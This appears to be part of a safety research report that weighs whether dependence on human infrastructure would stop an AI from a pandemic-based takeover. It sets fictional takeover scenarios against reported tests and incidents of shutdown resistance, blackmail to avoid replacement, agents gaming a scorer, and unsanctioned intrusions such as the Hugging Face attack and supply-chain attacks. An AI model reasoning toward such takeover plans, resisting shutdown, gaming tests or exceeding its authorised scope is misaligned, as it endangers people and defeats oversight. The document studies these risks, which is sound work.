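A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction, without writing a story. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The three researchers considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but came to think that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible.

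Vermeer lists four things an AI would need:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing.
4. It would have to carry on without human support.

The fourth requirement is a form of the dependence argument, but Vermeer bases it on the difficulty of killing everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Communities would also isolate themselves. An AI that wanted extinction would therefore have to keep working after society had collapsed in order to hunt down survivors. An AI that stopped working halfway would fall short of extinction, which is RAND's standard, but it might already have killed billions of people.

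| Work | When the killing starts | Who survives | Who does the work afterwards | What would have to go right for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Mid-2030, after the robot economy is complete | Nobody | Robots | People build the robots, rivals agree to merge, and nobody finds out in time |
| Clymer | Mid-2026, long before there are enough robots | 3% of humanity | Recruits and captured survivors, then robots by 2031 | Enough bases survive retaliation, and unskilled recruits can rebuild industry |
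| Sable, as told by SuperSummary | While the AI still needs human workers | About 90% after six months, later far fewer | People, then increasingly androids | Nobody traces the disease, and robot production grows during the disaster |
| RAND, as described in Scientific American | No date | Nobody, if the AI succeeds | The AI's own machines | The AI has all four capabilities at once |

### Choosing whom to protect

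Clymer, Yudkowsky and Soares all imagine destruction that is only partial at first. Partial destruction would appeal to an AI that couldn't safely wait, because it might remove opponents while leaving some of the workers the AI needed. But a disease that nobody can aim will reach those workers too unless the AI protects them, and the more workers there are, the harder it is to protect them unnoticed.

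Suppose each person whom the AI protects beforehand has one chance in a thousand of saying something that leads investigators to the plan. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − 0.999^n,

or about 10% for a hundred people, 63% for a thousand and more than 99.99% for ten thousand. The rate is invented, but secrecy favours a small group, while even Cotra's most optimistic case for an AI that still relied on people involved thousands of them. Their families make the problem worse. A grid engineer whose children are dying may not come to work, so the AI might have to protect three or four people for every worker it wanted.

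U3 avoids part of this problem by telling its recruits nothing until the pandemic has started. It also chooses people for their obedience, drawing on criminal gangs and cults, which are unlikely to include many of the technicians who service lithography machines. Clymer assumes that an AI's instructions can make up for the recruits' lack of training. That may be true of assembling radios, but it is much less likely to be true of work that depends on tacit knowledge.

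Sable protects people after the release, which looks much easier to hide than protecting them beforehand. Everyone wants the treatment, and governments would probably put power-station crews near the front of the queue anyway, as many did with COVID-19 vaccines. If statisticians noticed that turbine operators were surviving unusually often, official priorities would explain it. The plan's weakness is that Sable has to keep control of the treatment. If researchers found a treatment that didn't depend on Sable, it could no longer choose whom to save, and patients would no longer need its data centres running to get treated.

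### Could 3% of humanity run the factories?

An unnamed reader of Clymer's story objected that 3% of the population could not maintain all the industry the AI needed, so the AI would soon stop functioning. Three percent of eight billion people is about 240 million, which is more than the tens of millions of workers Cotra thinks today's AI systems need. The objection therefore fails if it is only about the number of people.

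It is much stronger as an objection about skills. If each person has a 3% chance of surviving, a skill that a thousand people share will have about 30 survivors, and the AI could try to find them. If only 20 people in the world can keep a certain machine working, the chance that any of them survives is

1 − 0.97^20,

or about 46%. An industry that relied on 50 such groups would almost certainly lose several skills completely. Some might be dispensable, and an AI might relearn others from manuals, but this would take time and spoil a lot of material.

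How long the AI could keep running depends on how long its existing chips last. At the failure rates from Meta's Llama 3 run, about 63% of its chips would still be usable after five years if the AI could use every working chip, but only about 2.5% would be if each fault disabled a whole server and nobody repaired it. U3's recruits could swap parts between servers, which would keep the share closer to 63%. U3 might therefore last until its robots took over in 2031 without making any advanced chips.

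Electricity is a bigger gap in the story. Clymer gives the bases batteries but does not say what charges them, and the new nuclear plants appear only around 2029. Before the attack, U3 runs largely in its developer's data centres, which would lose power when the grid failed. Its hidden chips are equivalent to about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which would draw roughly 10 to 15 megawatts with their servers and cooling. A few solar farms with large batteries could supply that, but U3 would have had to build and hide them before the attack.

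Sparing one region would not be enough either. If an AI kept Taiwan healthy but lost Taiwan's foreign suppliers, the chip factories there would gradually stop working. The AI would need any partial destruction to spare the workers at many particular sites, as well as the ships and ports that connect them.

### Survivors who fight back

The reader who doubted the 3% also predicted that a sudden global pandemic would make everyone suspect the AI, and that an enraged public would destroy it. Clymer includes a version of this. After Russia surrenders to U3, the United States and China fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities and destroy much of the infrastructure U3 had just gained. Analysts also search satellite images for U3's bases, and the two countries fire their remaining missiles at the bases they find.

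U3 survives because many of the bases are decoys and because the old armies can no longer repair their equipment. This is plausible, since armies depend on supply chains too. But U3 is short of repair crews for the same reason, and it has to defend fixed assets such as factories, while its opponents only have to hide and shoot.

Sable avoids the problem because people blame somebody else, and its whole plan depends on that. If investigators traced the disease to Sable a month later, patients would struggle to decide whether to switch off the AI treating them, and some governments would surely switch it off.

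### Weaker opponents and dependent survivors

In the stories, the AIs also gain a lot. The release weakens U3's opponents and leaves survivors who need U3's food and vaccines. Sable gains even more, because people give it all the world's computing power and stop objecting to robots.

The worked model gives a rough idea of how heavily an AI's gain from partial destruction depends on whether robot factories speed up or slow down during a catastrophe. In the earlier example, an AI that cut its hazard rate to 0.05 a year gained nothing, because the release also slowed its progress towards self-sufficiency. If progress continued at the old rate, the plan would be worth 0.61 instead of 0.19. If the rate doubled, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to imagine, the plan would be worth 0.78.

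Automation would probably slow down, at least at first. If workers died at the same rate as everyone else, Sable's disease would kill, in six months, about thirteen times the share of workers that influenza killed in the United States in 1918. The survivors would badly want robots, but robot factories also need parts, power and skilled staff. Demand might eventually overcome these shortages, but Sable would have to survive until then with a shrinking workforce.

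### Threatening instead of releasing

An AI that had a pathogen could also threaten to release it unless people obeyed. If they gave in, the AI would keep every power station and every worker. No AI in the stories relies on this threat. U3 comes closest when it demands surrender, but by then it has already released the disease and is offering to relieve the damage rather than prevent it.

Making a threat reveals the AI and gives its developers a strong reason to switch it off, when they may have seen none before. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 rejects an open coup because people could probably still shut it down, and the same reasoning would apply to open blackmail. An AI with copies in several countries would be safer from shutdown, but investigators everywhere would be looking for the copies.

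People would also have to believe that the AI had the weapon. An attacker with bombers can prove this by destroying one city. In May 1940 German aircraft killed around a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army surrendered when other cities faced bombing too. Nobody can demonstrate a contagious disease on one city and promise that it will stop there. U3 sends the Russian government samples of vaccines and crops. These prove that it can help, but they would be weaker evidence that it has a weapon if nobody were ill yet.

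Even people who believed the AI had the weapon might doubt that it would use it. An AI that needs human workers would ruin itself by carrying out the threat, and might leave nobody to take its later threats more seriously. Its dependence on humans therefore weakens its threats as well as its reasons for a release. The threats would still not be safe to ignore, because the AI might misjudge its own position or have a goal that didn't require its survival.

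Finally, people must believe that obeying the AI is better for them than refusing. If the AI would still have the pathogen after they gave in, they could expect more demands. They might prefer to fight early, while it still needed their power stations.

### Would better defences deter the AI?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts the scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely change, although people in the same scenario can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029.

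He expects better ventilation and air filtering to cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate notice of infection to cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences to cut it by half as much again. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the factor by which transmission would fall, and thinks this would stop even measles. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so a factor of 18 would be just about enough, but a factor of 10 would leave each patient infecting more than one other person. An AI might also choose something worse than measles. Buterin admits that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life or tiny armed drones, though he doubts that either could produce a sudden, complete victory.

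His main claim is that even imperfect protection would strongly deter an AI that already held a powerful position, if an attack would probably fail in part. This deterrent could still work after the AI stopped depending on human infrastructure. It would work less well on U3, which expected rivals to overtake it and had less to lose.

Answering in the discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack if a friendly AI of similar ability did the preparing. But nobody builds such an AI in the race ending. The best AIs are all misaligned and cooperate with each other, so people would be asking the attackers to design the defences. Yudkowsky added that defensive AI has not kept ahead of harm so far. If it had, he wrote, there would already be an AI to talk people out of psychosis induced by other AIs.

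Tom Davidson, another participant, thought that sabotaging the defences might expose the AI. Human experts could list the 50 most promising ideas themselves, and would become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that they could ever agree on what the omission meant. Lukas Finnveden replied that an AI company whose whole staff wanted such defences could put real pressure on its AI, and Kokotajlo conceded that this would be a different situation. He had been imagining a company where the managers trusted the AI and only a few employees were worried.

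Kokotajlo also conceded that the real event would probably be "a lot less... clean" than the one he had written, perhaps a messy war. He said the authors had wanted to keep the story short and simple. A messy war would matter more for an AI that still needs people than for Consensus-1, which could fight one with robots it already had.

Buterin says his defences would work only if local authorities that the AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack all the defences at once, and it doesn't control information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. In the race ending, the AI has already captured governments and the media, so at least one of these conditions fails. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative story showing who would build the defences and when, and predicted that he would find it hard.

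Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic than either of them. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that a superintelligence would always find a route nobody had closed. That may be true of a superintelligence, but Sable isn't one when it releases the disease. It can't yet redesign itself without changing its own goals, and it has to use a pandemic because it can't reach the military AIs it fears. Better defences might well deter or defeat an AI at that level.

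### Extinction and loss of control

Critics of the RAND team accept much of its arithmetic but object to its focus on extinction. People who seize power rarely kill all their new subjects. The bombing of Rotterdam killed about 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then pursue its other goals without hurry, including extinction if it wanted that. RAND's figure of 800,000 survivors would not be reassuring if the AI ruled them.

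One reply to the critics is that the team deliberately chose a narrow subject. Vermeer wrote that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society was "not enough for us". He also warned that someone might plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. The critics are right, though, that an AI could take control while it still relied on people, just as conquerors usually want the power stations running and make the existing staff run them.

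### What a story can establish

Writing a scenario helps show whether a plan holds together. Accounting for food, recruits, retaliation and repairs in Clymer's story reveals that the power supply is missing, which could end the plan. The story also has a harmless error in its dates, with the war beginning in July 2026 and the pandemic, two weeks later, in June.

A scenario can't establish how likely its events are, and the writers mostly agree. Clymer calls his scenario "my worst nightmare", not a prediction, and admits that his guesses are probably wildly off. *AI 2027* did aim for accuracy, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. But it compares guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than the best humans to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

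In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a story becomes less probable with every choice the writer makes. A plot that needs ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance, has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. They add that many paths can lead to the same ending, so the ending may be much more likely than any one path. This is correct, but one story can't show how many other paths exist. They predict only the ending, and their arguments for it are elsewhere in the book.

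How plausible a story feels is a poor guide too. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events. They consider a sudden leap to superintelligence entirely plausible, but thought it would make the story feel less plausible.

Changing the assumptions is a better test. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how AI in Context retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video, giving the AI abilities closer to those of current models. This Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. The plot still works, which suggests that it doesn't need the original Sable's wordless reasoning or unified mind. A retelling in which robot factories closed during the pandemic would test the dependence argument more directly.

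In all three stories, the AI also correctly judges how much it depends on human infrastructure. None describes an AI that attacks, kills people, loses power sooner than it expected, and shuts down a week later. That story would be just as coherent, and in titotal's simulations with many competing AIs, the first attack usually came too early.

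## Tests and incidents: do AI systems weigh their own survival?

The fictional AIs all know what keeps them running. Since 2025, researchers have observed how real AI systems behave when facing shutdown, replacement or failing equipment, which gives some evidence of whether they consider their own survival. The results need careful reading because behaviour that looks like self-preservation can have other causes. A night watchman who stays after the office tells him to go home may be afraid of losing his job, but he may also want to finish his round or have misunderstood the message. Dependence on human infrastructure restrains an AI only if the AI thinks about its own future, as the frightened watchman does.

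### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that its computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

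The unfinished task can explain most of this resistance, since a model that shuts down can't solve the remaining problems. Schlatter and colleagues found that resistance also varied with how clearly the prompt told the model to allow the shutdown and how strongly it presented the shutdown as a threat to the model's survival. In 2025, two researchers at Google DeepMind repeated an early version of the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the resistance disappeared once they told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems.

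*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that they do so when the request and the reasons for it are clear. It also suggests that most of the results from twelve of the thirteen models may be evidence against widespread resistance, and notes that nothing seriously harmful was at stake. A model that keeps running to solve two more maths problems might still allow itself to be switched off to prevent a disaster.

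How far ahead the models were planning matters most for the dependence argument, and a list of maths problems takes only a few minutes to finish.

### The threat of replacement

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests in which 16 models from several developers worked as email assistants at fictional companies. In the best-known version, the assistant read that an executive would replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room, and many models cancelled the emergency alert that would have saved him.

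In an account reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic attributed this behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and reported that models from every provider tested showed at least some willingness to act harmfully. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use at the time.

Anthropic also tried to separate the possible causes. In some runs, the company's plans conflicted with the assistant's assigned goal, but the assistant did not face replacement. In others, it faced replacement without any such conflict. For some models, either condition alone was enough to produce blackmail. This is better evidence of self-preservation than the maths problems, because in some runs the models had little else to protect.

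The objection is that the tests practically invited blackmail. The assistant had few other options, and the compromising email was hard to miss. Language models have been trained on many stories in which somebody in that position uses such an email, so they may have been continuing a familiar plot. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute compared work of this kind with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which hopeful scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the cases where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. One would expect the opposite from a model that was merely playing along with a test, though what a model writes about its beliefs is not always reliable.

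Even if the models were trying to protect themselves, they acted only against a person who was about to switch them off. Blackmailing him did not endanger the computers they ran on, so in these tests the models never had to choose between getting rid of an opponent and keeping the staff they needed.

### Copying itself on request

The UK institute has also measured the skills an AI would need to copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running. In April 2025 it published 86 tasks in 20 groups, such as renting computing power and obtaining a copy of a model's weights. The best of the five models it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions. It had trouble with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. By December 2025, the institute reported success rates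 of about 60% for the best models, up from 5% in 2023.

The models in these tests were following instructions, so the results measure ability. A model that scored 100% might not try to copy itself without instructions. A copy on rented computers would still depend on the cloud company's staff.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone asking them to. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which each agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string of text. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers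 between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' reasons. Its three investigators, including Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written in their reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

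Many of the exercises were impossible because of errors in the test. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other. The agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to trick the scoring program, and hoped that Hugging Face's private files would reveal how it worked. METR had an AI classify the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

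| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers, tools or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The list does not include survival. The classification is rough because METR did not have time to check it in detail, and METR warns that its AI helpers made mistakes and may have been too charitable. OpenAI emphasizes the search for ready-made solutions more than METR does, but both describe agents that were trying to pass a test. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

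The agents, though technically skilled, also misjudged their own situation. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the secret strings, which would have earned them full marks. They did not submit the strings because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a second AI would examine their records and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents therefore broke into a company's computers to get around a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up.

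On 25 July, the attack also led OpenAI to stop all training and use of the internal research model and other models derived from it, and the company has since locked away the copies. An AI that valued its own survival should have worried about this beforehand. METR found that the agents thought constantly about deceiving the automatic scorer, but found only rare and weak reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, who could shut the model down.

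### Agents that gave up their own runs

Each agent had a limited computing budget, and its run ended when it used up the budget or submitted an answer. Many agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, to find out something useful to the others. One organiser told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". If the agents had been trying mainly to stay active, they would have guarded their remaining budget instead.

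They considered the risks to their own runs first. One agent had prepared an experiment to learn more about the scorer but deleted it shortly before submitting its answer. It had put the risk of spoiling its own exercise at perhaps more than 20%, and the chance that the experiment would help at less than 5%. Another agent had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run early. It agreed after the others urged it on, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" because it had seen its secret string and expected to be disqualified.

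These agents valued their own continuation as a means to a good score. Once an agent thought its exercise was lost, it had little reason to go on and became easy to recruit for risky work. In the worked model, an AI is likewise more willing to gamble when its alternative is poor. The agents' altruism makes prediction harder, though. An AI that will sacrifice itself for others may still care about the computers the group depends on, so a threat to all of those computers could restrain it even when a threat to its own run would not.

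### Did any agent protect what it relied on?

In the incident in these records that comes closest to the dependence argument, a group of agents broke infrastructure it relied on heavily. The agents used a package server to fetch software, exchange messages and reach the internet. On 4 July, a few days before the attack, earlier agents sent the server so much traffic that it stopped working. OpenAI investigated, took it offline and replaced it, which erased the agents' messages. METR saw only one agent's record from before the replacement, which is far too little to show whether any of them had thought about the danger.

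Later agents took more care of shared resources. They adopted rules that let one agent announce a hold on a resource or veto a change to it. In one case, a file that several agents needed had disappeared, and the agent responsible for it was not responding. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated to replace the file without permission. It checked what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The rules worked less well when another agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier proposal and then went ahead.

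The agents also learned from accidents. After one volunteer tried to force its container to reset and never reported back, others waited about ten minutes and then warned everybody not to repeat the test. When several volunteers fell silent during another experiment, an agent told the rest to stop. The group could learn from these failures because other agents were still running. If an AI released a pandemic and lost its power supply, no agents would be left to learn from the mistake.

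All these precautions protected software, files or the agents' own runs. METR describes no agent that considered the technicians or the electricity these depended on. One agent lost access to a service during the attack because Hugging Face was locking the intruders out. The agent guessed that too much activity had overloaded the service and decided to wait until it recovered, apparently assuming that somebody would repair it.

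Another agent found a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but didn't use it. It gave "huge ethical risks" as its reason and didn't mention that the agents were using those machines. This restraint was welcome, but it didn't come from the agent's dependence on the machines.

### Other intrusions in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, a common kind of hacking practice. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the exercises connected to the internet.

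In one case, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 systems, according to the news agency Anadolu. As with the npm worms of 2025, whoever publishes such a package cannot choose who installs it, and AI developers may be among those who do. Mythos 5 had an exercise to finish, which seems to be the main reason it published the package. Anthropic also found what it calls biased reasoning in the incident and could not trace it to a single cause. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

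The UK institute had similar trouble with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during a cybersecurity test. According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, it counted 19 distinct unsanctioned actions, some against real people and organisations, but knew of no real-world harm. The institute said the agent kept pursuing the objective it had been given, SecurityBrief UK reports. The software developer Simon Willison was not surprised, noting that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

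The institute then tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, this time in a complete simulation and again without the filters. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people trust and build on, though nobody had asked it to. The Next Web reported this result in September, along with a rate of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Astra created fake identities, and that it sometimes asked for permission and then continued without human approval.

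The published figures don't establish why Astra did this, but an agent that goes outside its assignment to complete it would fit the pattern of the other incidents. The figures also give little indication of how often agents behave this way in general. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents that acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. People collected these cases because something had gone wrong, and nobody knows how many other runs were uneventful.

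### Stating the argument and acting on it

A chatbot could probably explain the dependence argument well if asked whether an AI should release a pandemic while people still ran the power stations. That would not show that the same model would produce the argument unprompted halfway through a difficult task.

None of the experiments and investigations described here involved asking models about their need for human upkeep. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether present systems would hold back from a catastrophic act because they depend on people.

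The incidents give a reason to expect a gap between what a model writes and what it does. Agents in the Hugging Face attack often wrote that it was outside their assignment, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but most joined anyway. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If an agent can state a moral objection and still carry on, it could do the same with an objection based on its own upkeep.

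To find out whether a model holds back because it depends on infrastructure, researchers would have to let it act without mentioning that argument to it. They could give an agent a simulated task in which the quickest way to finish would disable a service, and compare runs in which the agent needs that service with runs in which only other people do. If it held back equally often in both, something other than dependence would be restraining it. They could also vary how soon the damage takes effect. If an agent protects a service it will need in five minutes but not one its successors will need next week, its dependence would do little to prevent a slow disaster such as a pandemic.

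### Why more capable systems may behave differently

The agents in these tests did not mention who would maintain their computers next year. Their assignments ended within minutes or days, so we would expect the same of even a very perceptive AI. A system running a project for several years would have more reason to learn who keeps its power on.

OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to its research model, the model increasingly probed off-limits computers, partly because doing so sometimes earned it rewards. Rewards for completing long projects might likewise teach a future system to protect its tools, including from the people in charge of them.

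Laboratory rates don't carry over directly to products either. In OpenAI's later experiments, the models' tendency to break into other computers during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A misaligned AI that had escaped its developers' control would not have to keep those instructions, so the lower rate is a better guide to ordinary customers' use than to an escaped AI's behavior.

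Future investigators may also have less evidence. METR could read the agents' reasoning, and the agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not read it. Even so, agents had faked command results in about 7% of the records. The fakes METR found were small, obvious trials, and it can't rule out that it missed subtler ones. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack. A more capable system that had thought carefully about its dependence on people might not reveal its conclusion, especially if it had decided that it could soon manage without them.
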